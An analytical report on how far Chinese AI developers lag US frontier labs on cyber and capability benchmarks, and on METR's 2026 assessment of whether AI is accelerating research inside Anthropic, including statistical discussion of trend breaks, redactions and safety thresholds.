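Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. AISI and CAISI published a joint cyber evaluation a week later and updated it on 12 August. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the most recent cyber-capable frontier models, but did not give the lag in months.

In their tests on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack described earlier, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview had averaged 22 in April and finished three times. Kimi K3's average fell between the two, so it was roughly three to five months behind on this test. The best US models had meanwhile reached an average of 28.5 steps.

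On ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. A score of zero can't be matched to a date when the leading models performed at the same level, so the lag on the most dangerous part of the test is unknown.

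Followers can also matter because their models cost less to run. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

### Indicators other than test scores

Test results are available only after a developer has built a model, so analysts also look at computing power, money, research output and staff, which might reveal a new competitor earlier.

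Computing clusters limit what a developer can attempt, but developers differ greatly in how much capability they get from the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, while Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, released six months later. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher, 148.2 to 147.4, with about 1/86 of the compute. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but even a tenfold error would leave a large difference. Many recent closed models have no compute estimate.

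Compute estimates can also miss where companies get their computing capacity and how they use it. A count of clusters in China would have missed the capacity that Chinese companies rented elsewhere in Asia. The size of a model's initial training run also reveals less than it used to. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. Post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from general text, rises from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while initial training falls from 67% to a projected 7%.

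Electricity is an even less direct measure. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two thirds of it, and that power can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack.

Revenue and spending are also poor guides to a follower's position. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of about $30 billion by the end of that year. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only months behind. Followers can save money by using methods others have already found and by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), three US security agencies accused Chinese developers on 8 September 2026 of extracting capabilities from US models in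 this way. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress came from distillation. If distillation did contribute, a short lag would partly reflect the leaders' work, and better protection of US models could lengthen the lag.

Publications and citations show where research is strong, and The Korea Times reports that the United States leads China in both. But papers take years to collect citations, and companies may keep the methods behind their newest models secret. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, a longer delay than any of the lags above, so patents can help explain how a developer became strong but rarely show which developers will be strong next.

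Staff movements are more timely but easy to misread. Prominent researchers have returned from the United States to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at US institutions in 2025. This is good evidence against a mass return, but the study excludes people who trained in China and never left, so it is weak evidence about developers that hire within China.

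### Which indicators had pointed to DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that was cheaper than similar US models, and stock markets around the world fell. Researchers can test the indicators by checking which ones had pointed to DeepSeek before the release.

Benchmarks gave the clearest warning. DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, scores 133.1 on the Epoch index, above the 129.4 of OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o but well below the 142.8 of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Epoch AI calculated these scores later, but anyone could have tested V3 because DeepSeek had made it downloadable. An older table from Epoch AI also lists a DeepSeek chat model as scoring 42% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's research papers were also informative. One from February 2024 introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm the company later used for R1,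 but a reader would have needed to recognise its importance, which a citation count couldn't have shown so early.

Computing power and staff numbers would both have misled analysts about DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that its V3 model took about a sixth as much training compute as GPT-4, which was almost two years older. Even at the end of 2025, DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

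Past lags were also poor predictors of later ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but R1 appeared only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A forecaster who expected another year-long lag would have predicted the first capable open reasoning model for late 2025.

Public attention and downloads came later. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reported in September that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. The attention didn't necessarily mean that people were using the models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of many of the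 tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 caused similar surprise. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described awe among developers and alarm in Washington. Yet eight months earlier, CAISI had called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable model from a Chinese developer.

Good scores can also give false alarms, and two well-known successes can't show how often that happens. In November 2023, the Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-34B, which scores 117.4 on the Epoch index, above the 113.1 of Meta's larger Llama 2-70B from that July. An analyst might reasonably have listed 01.AI as a rising competitor, but by 2026 it no longer appeared among the leading Chinese developers. Benchmarks are therefore more useful for choosing which newcomers to examine closely than for predicting which will last.

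### How long a lead lasts

The lead on the Epoch index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Many of these changes were small. Two entries in the table of record-setting models beat the previous record by only 0.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. The confidence intervals of neighbouring leaders overlap almost completely, so taking the lead often doesn't show that a model is better than the previous leader.

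The leading Chinese developer changes often too. In CAISI's evaluations, Moonshot had the most capable Chinese model in November 2025 and DeepSeek in April 2026. Z.ai probably had the best open-weight model in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 surpassed that model on cyber tests in July.

Rankings can exaggerate these shifts because they count models instead of companies. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September. The Korea Times names four companies whose new models had overtaken Kimi K3 or stayed ahead of it, so Moonshot may have fallen only from third to fifth among developers.

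A list of key players stays current longer if it includes every company within a set distance of the record. At about 13 points a year, six months of progress on the Epoch index is about 6.6 points. In late April 2026, at least OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had models within that distance. Widening the limit to a year added Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The wider limit is safer for a threshold that is a year away, because a company can catch up quickly. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which wasn't its largest model, was about 17 points below the record. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was less than three points below.

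The following list describes the position in late November 2026.

| Role | Organisations | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index with 65, and all four companies are ahead of every Chinese developer |
| Possible frontier developer | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Ahead of Kimi K3 in September |
| Close followers | Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the same index; GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October |
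| Suppliers | Nvidia, Huawei, Asian data-centre operators | Chinese developers want Nvidia's chips, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's |
| Evaluators | AISI, CAISI, METR, Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis | Tests and indices cited above |
| Governments | United States, China, United Kingdom | US limits on chips and rented computing power |

Which close follower matters most depends on the capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index, but GLM-5.3 was ahead on Epoch AI's cyber index and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on LiveBench.

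The gap between 65 and 47 isn't comparable with the gap in June, when the best closed model scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51, because Artificial Analysis has since changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to about nine months, from three to six, if US developers block distillation. This is a conditional forecast, so an analyst who records current lags should leave it out until someone has tested the new models.

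## Measuring acceleration inside AI companies

Anyone who tracks only released models will miss progress that companies are using internally. Missing it matters more if AI has begun to speed up AI research, because a company may never release the models that first set a faster pace. In autumn 2026, METR measured the pace of progress inside Anthropic, while OpenAI and Google published data on how well AI agents did tasks from the companies' own researchers. Readers drew opposite conclusions from the two kinds of evidence.

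### Finding a change of slope

To test whether progress has accelerated, an analyst can fit a line that may bend once:

score = a + b × t + c × (time since the break) + error

The third term is zero until the break. The score rises by b points a year before the break and by b + c points a year afterwards, so the acceleration factor is (b + c) / b. If c is zero, the line has no break.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has an extra parameter, so the analyst has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. This is harder when a program chooses the break date by trying every date and keeping the best fit, because random scatter nearly always makes some date look like a turning point. One remedy is to generate many artificial records with the same scatter and no break, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds a bend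 as large as the one in the real data.

A recent break in a trend is easy to miss. Suppose an index is measured every six months and rises 10 points a year for three years, then 20 points in the fourth. The best straight line through the nine readings rises 11.8 points a year and is within 4.7 points of every reading, so moderate noise in the scores could hide the break. A short record also gives a poor estimate of the new rate. If each score has a random error of 2 points, a slope fitted to eight models spread evenly over one year has a standard error of about 2.2 points a year, compared with 0.7 if the models were spread over three years.

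Epoch AI found one acceleration in the growth of the best score on its Capabilities Index. Using data up to December 2025, it estimated that the score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In a later analysis, with data up to September 2026, the rate was 14 points a year since September 2024. The public record therefore shows a steady pace since the acceleration.

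*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* points out that METR's first sign of a speed-up in 2024 rested on only six data points. So few points could easily have been misleading, although METR's later measurements roughly confirmed the speed-up.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

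METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR compared the past year's gain to Anthropic's progress between October 2023 and October 2025.

METR also made an overall judgement, drawing on interviews and confidential data. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

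*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged more widely, from 1.1 to 2.9, when METR changed its assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters because whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the scale. If an analyst stretches the upper part of a scale, a straight line curves upwards. Benchmark scores near the ceiling can be stretched a lot. On the logit scale, a rise from 95% to 98% equals a rise from 50% to 72%, so a few faulty questions can greatly change the estimated capability. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

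The factor also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The estimated acceleration depends as much on the earlier growth rate as on the recent one. The chart in METR's assessment shows scores rising about 29 points a year since October 2025, which implies about 15 points a year before that. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal rate had been 18 points a year, the recent rate would be 1.6 times as fast.

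### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a released model, had reported an acceleration of 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it also had scores for newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

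These extra points help distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier models in spring 2026. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Anthropic made one large step and then returned to its old pace. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

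They don't rule out a mixture of the two. An analyst can allow for a jump by adding a fixed number of points to every score after a certain date. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart this way and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. dprkay used an AI model to redraw the chart and judged the fit informally, so the result is a reason to test the alternative but not a competing estimate.

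The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters most for distant thresholds. At 15 points a year, a jump of 10 points brings every later crossing forward by eight months, while a steeper slope brings forward distant crossings by more than near ones.

The new models also provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model and differ from its score by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay suspects that each pair shares the same initial training. METR also relied on Anthropic's scores, since it neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself.

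### Why METR ruled out training compute

Growth in computing power can explain an acceleration only if that growth speeds up. If a company triples its training compute every year, compute makes the same contribution to progress each year, and the index rises in a straight line. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas of the company's work and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Readers can't check this because the figures are confidential.

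If METR is right, other sources of progress must have accelerated by more than the index did. In the simple timeline model described earlier, METR's Kwa assumed that compute grew 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold. If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of their product, software progress has to become about 2.4 times as fast for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast while compute growth stays the same. This calculation illustrates how much acceleration remains to be explained, but it uses general assumptions about the industry, not Anthropic's figures.

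METR had considered such an acceleration unlikely, reasoning that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to increase remarkably. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and called this figure very uncertain. If the pace had doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without that contribution. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share.

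The interviews suggest how AI might have had this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and METR judged that it couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than AI coding agents. The public acceleration of 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributes that change to coding agents, which weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, so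 Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

This explanation fits both the timing and the steady public trend. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents, yet the best public scores show no second acceleration since 2024. The explanation fits less well with what Anthropic's researchers told METR about their work, and METR saw data on reinforcement learning that outsiders can't see. METR's view is compatible with part of the explanation, since other causes could have started the acceleration and AI could have sustained it.

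Spending is another possible cause. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster-growing spending and other inputs but don't determine how much AI contributed. Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict METR's on training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and data.

The two ways of dividing up the cause may count the same thing twice. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of copies of Claude on research tasks, an economist can record the cost as more input, while METR can record the result as help from AI. To separate them, researchers would have to estimate how much progress the same money would have bought without AI agents.

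### Why staff reports counted for little

Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains than the index shows. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

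A simple calculation shows how large that difference can be. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / 12)

For the overall speed-up to be 2, s has to be about 55%. A company's pace could therefore only double even if every answer in the poll were right, if those answers described just over half of the work. The rest, such as waiting for a training run to finish, would take as long as before.

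In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in a February risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noted that its earlier research had found people poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

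Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* describes a later survey, also small, in which one of 18 Anthropic researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. With so few answers, the 95% interval for the share of all such researchers who would agree runs from almost zero to 27%. Todd concluded that AI had made researchers more productive, but probably not enough to explain Mythos Preview's jump.

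Records of work don't rely on self-assessment, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before. If agents write longer code for the same purpose, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Only an AI model had checked the mathematics.

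### Below two, or about two

Anthropic also treats the size of the speed-up as a safety question. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

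None of the available measurements can distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3, so a company that has to act when the factor reaches 2 needs a rule for uncertain results. OpenAI follows such a rule when it applies a label because it can't rule out a dangerous capability. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

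Whether a threshold has been crossed can also depend on whether its wording counts all causes of acceleration or only AI. If total progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the first measure gives a factor of about 2 and the second about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

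### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR's full report to Anthropic was about 100 pages long.

Readers can see the AECI scores and fit other curves to them, as dprkay did, but they can't see METR's evidence on algorithmic progress, its details of possible bottlenecks, or its forecasts for future models. They can therefore question the factor of 1.9 but can hardly test the claims about compute and AI's share. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

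ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. On 5 November, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy. That analysis would add detail, but it would not be independent because Anthropic would be assessing itself.

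The process had other limits. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety midway through the process. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

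### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has been more open about how its agents perform in daily research. In September 2026, it published monthly success rates from January to July for tasks of different lengths, and in November it added more detail and a longer series with an updated method. Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model, but the chart covers only one period, so it shows the level of performance but not the rate of progress.

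Naam derives the 80% horizons mentioned earlier from these charts, 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. Extrapolations from capability scores to METR's scale give horizons of roughly nine and six hours, 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

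The adjustment can make a large difference. If 10% of tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. If success declines with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's tests, this cuts the 80% horizon to less than a third of its unadjusted length. Naam tested the effect of the uncertainty and found that it hardly changed the overall conclusions.

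The 80% standard also makes the agents look weaker than a 50% standard would. Assuming the same gradual decline in success as tasks get longer, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of almost three hours. This fits OpenAI's report that agents succeeded on 46% of its two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The 40-hour horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra is about 14 times that estimated 50% horizon. Since specialists may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, most of that gap could come from basing task lengths on different people's working times.

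More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's series would predict. If that continued, forecasts based on benchmark trends would give dates that are too early for real research, and the error would grow each month.

OpenAI's figures for longer tasks give a different impression. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which means the 50% horizon doubled about every 2.7 months with the gradual decline assumed above, or about every 4.6 months with a steeper one (a slope of 1 instead of 0.58). Both doubling times are close to METR's recent estimates. Unclear instructions and broken tools might explain the difference, because they can hold down success on short tasks even as agents get much better at long ones.

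Changes in the tasks could also hide progress, because researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve. A benchmark keeps its tasks fixed but leaves out much of the messiness of ordinary work. A company could keep the tasks both fixed and realistic by saving a sample of real tasks from one month and giving it to each new model.

Short horizons are also consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic, because METR measured how fast models were improving, while Naam describes how much agents can do without help. An agent that fails half of its three-hour tasks can still speed up research considerably if people give it many smaller jobs and check the results. Naam's figures are stronger evidence against the claim that AI can already replace researchers.

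### What a faster rate does to a date

If an AECI threshold is 15 points away and scores rise by 15 points a year, they will reach it in one year. At 1.9 times that rate, they will reach it in about six months, or four to eight months across the confidence interval. The table shows the other estimates and adds a threshold three times as far away.

| Assumed acceleration | Factor | 15 points away | 45 points away |
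|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 12 months | 36 months |
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 11 months | 33 months |
| Low end of METR's judgement | 1.3 | 9 months | 28 months |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 9 months | 26 months |
| Low end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 8 months | 24 months |
| Jump at Mythos and a steeper slope | 1.63 | 7 months | 22 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 6 months | 19 months |
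| High end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 4 months | 13 months |
| High end of METR's judgement | 3.0 | 4 months | 12 months |

These dates are for models inside Anthropic. The public would learn of a crossing later, or never if the company didn't release the model. A forecaster also shouldn't apply the factor to the whole industry, since the best public scores have continued to rise by about 14 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, fairly close to the 3.6 months reported in November. At 29 points a year, it would double every two months, and no published horizon series shows that.

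The table also assumes that the new rate stays constant. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. If AI sped up research further and the pace doubled again every year, the 45-point threshold would be 13 months away instead of 19. The 15-point threshold would move only from 6.3 months to 5.4.

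Future scores could help identify the cause. If it was a one-time gain from a new training method, Anthropic's slope should stay near 29 points a year or fall. If the main cause is AI assistance, the slope should keep rising as the assistants improve. With eight models a year and a random error of 2 points per score, the difference between two years' slopes has a standard error of about 3 points. A rise from 29 to 40 points a year would therefore be clear by late 2027 if Anthropic published the scores of its unreleased models.
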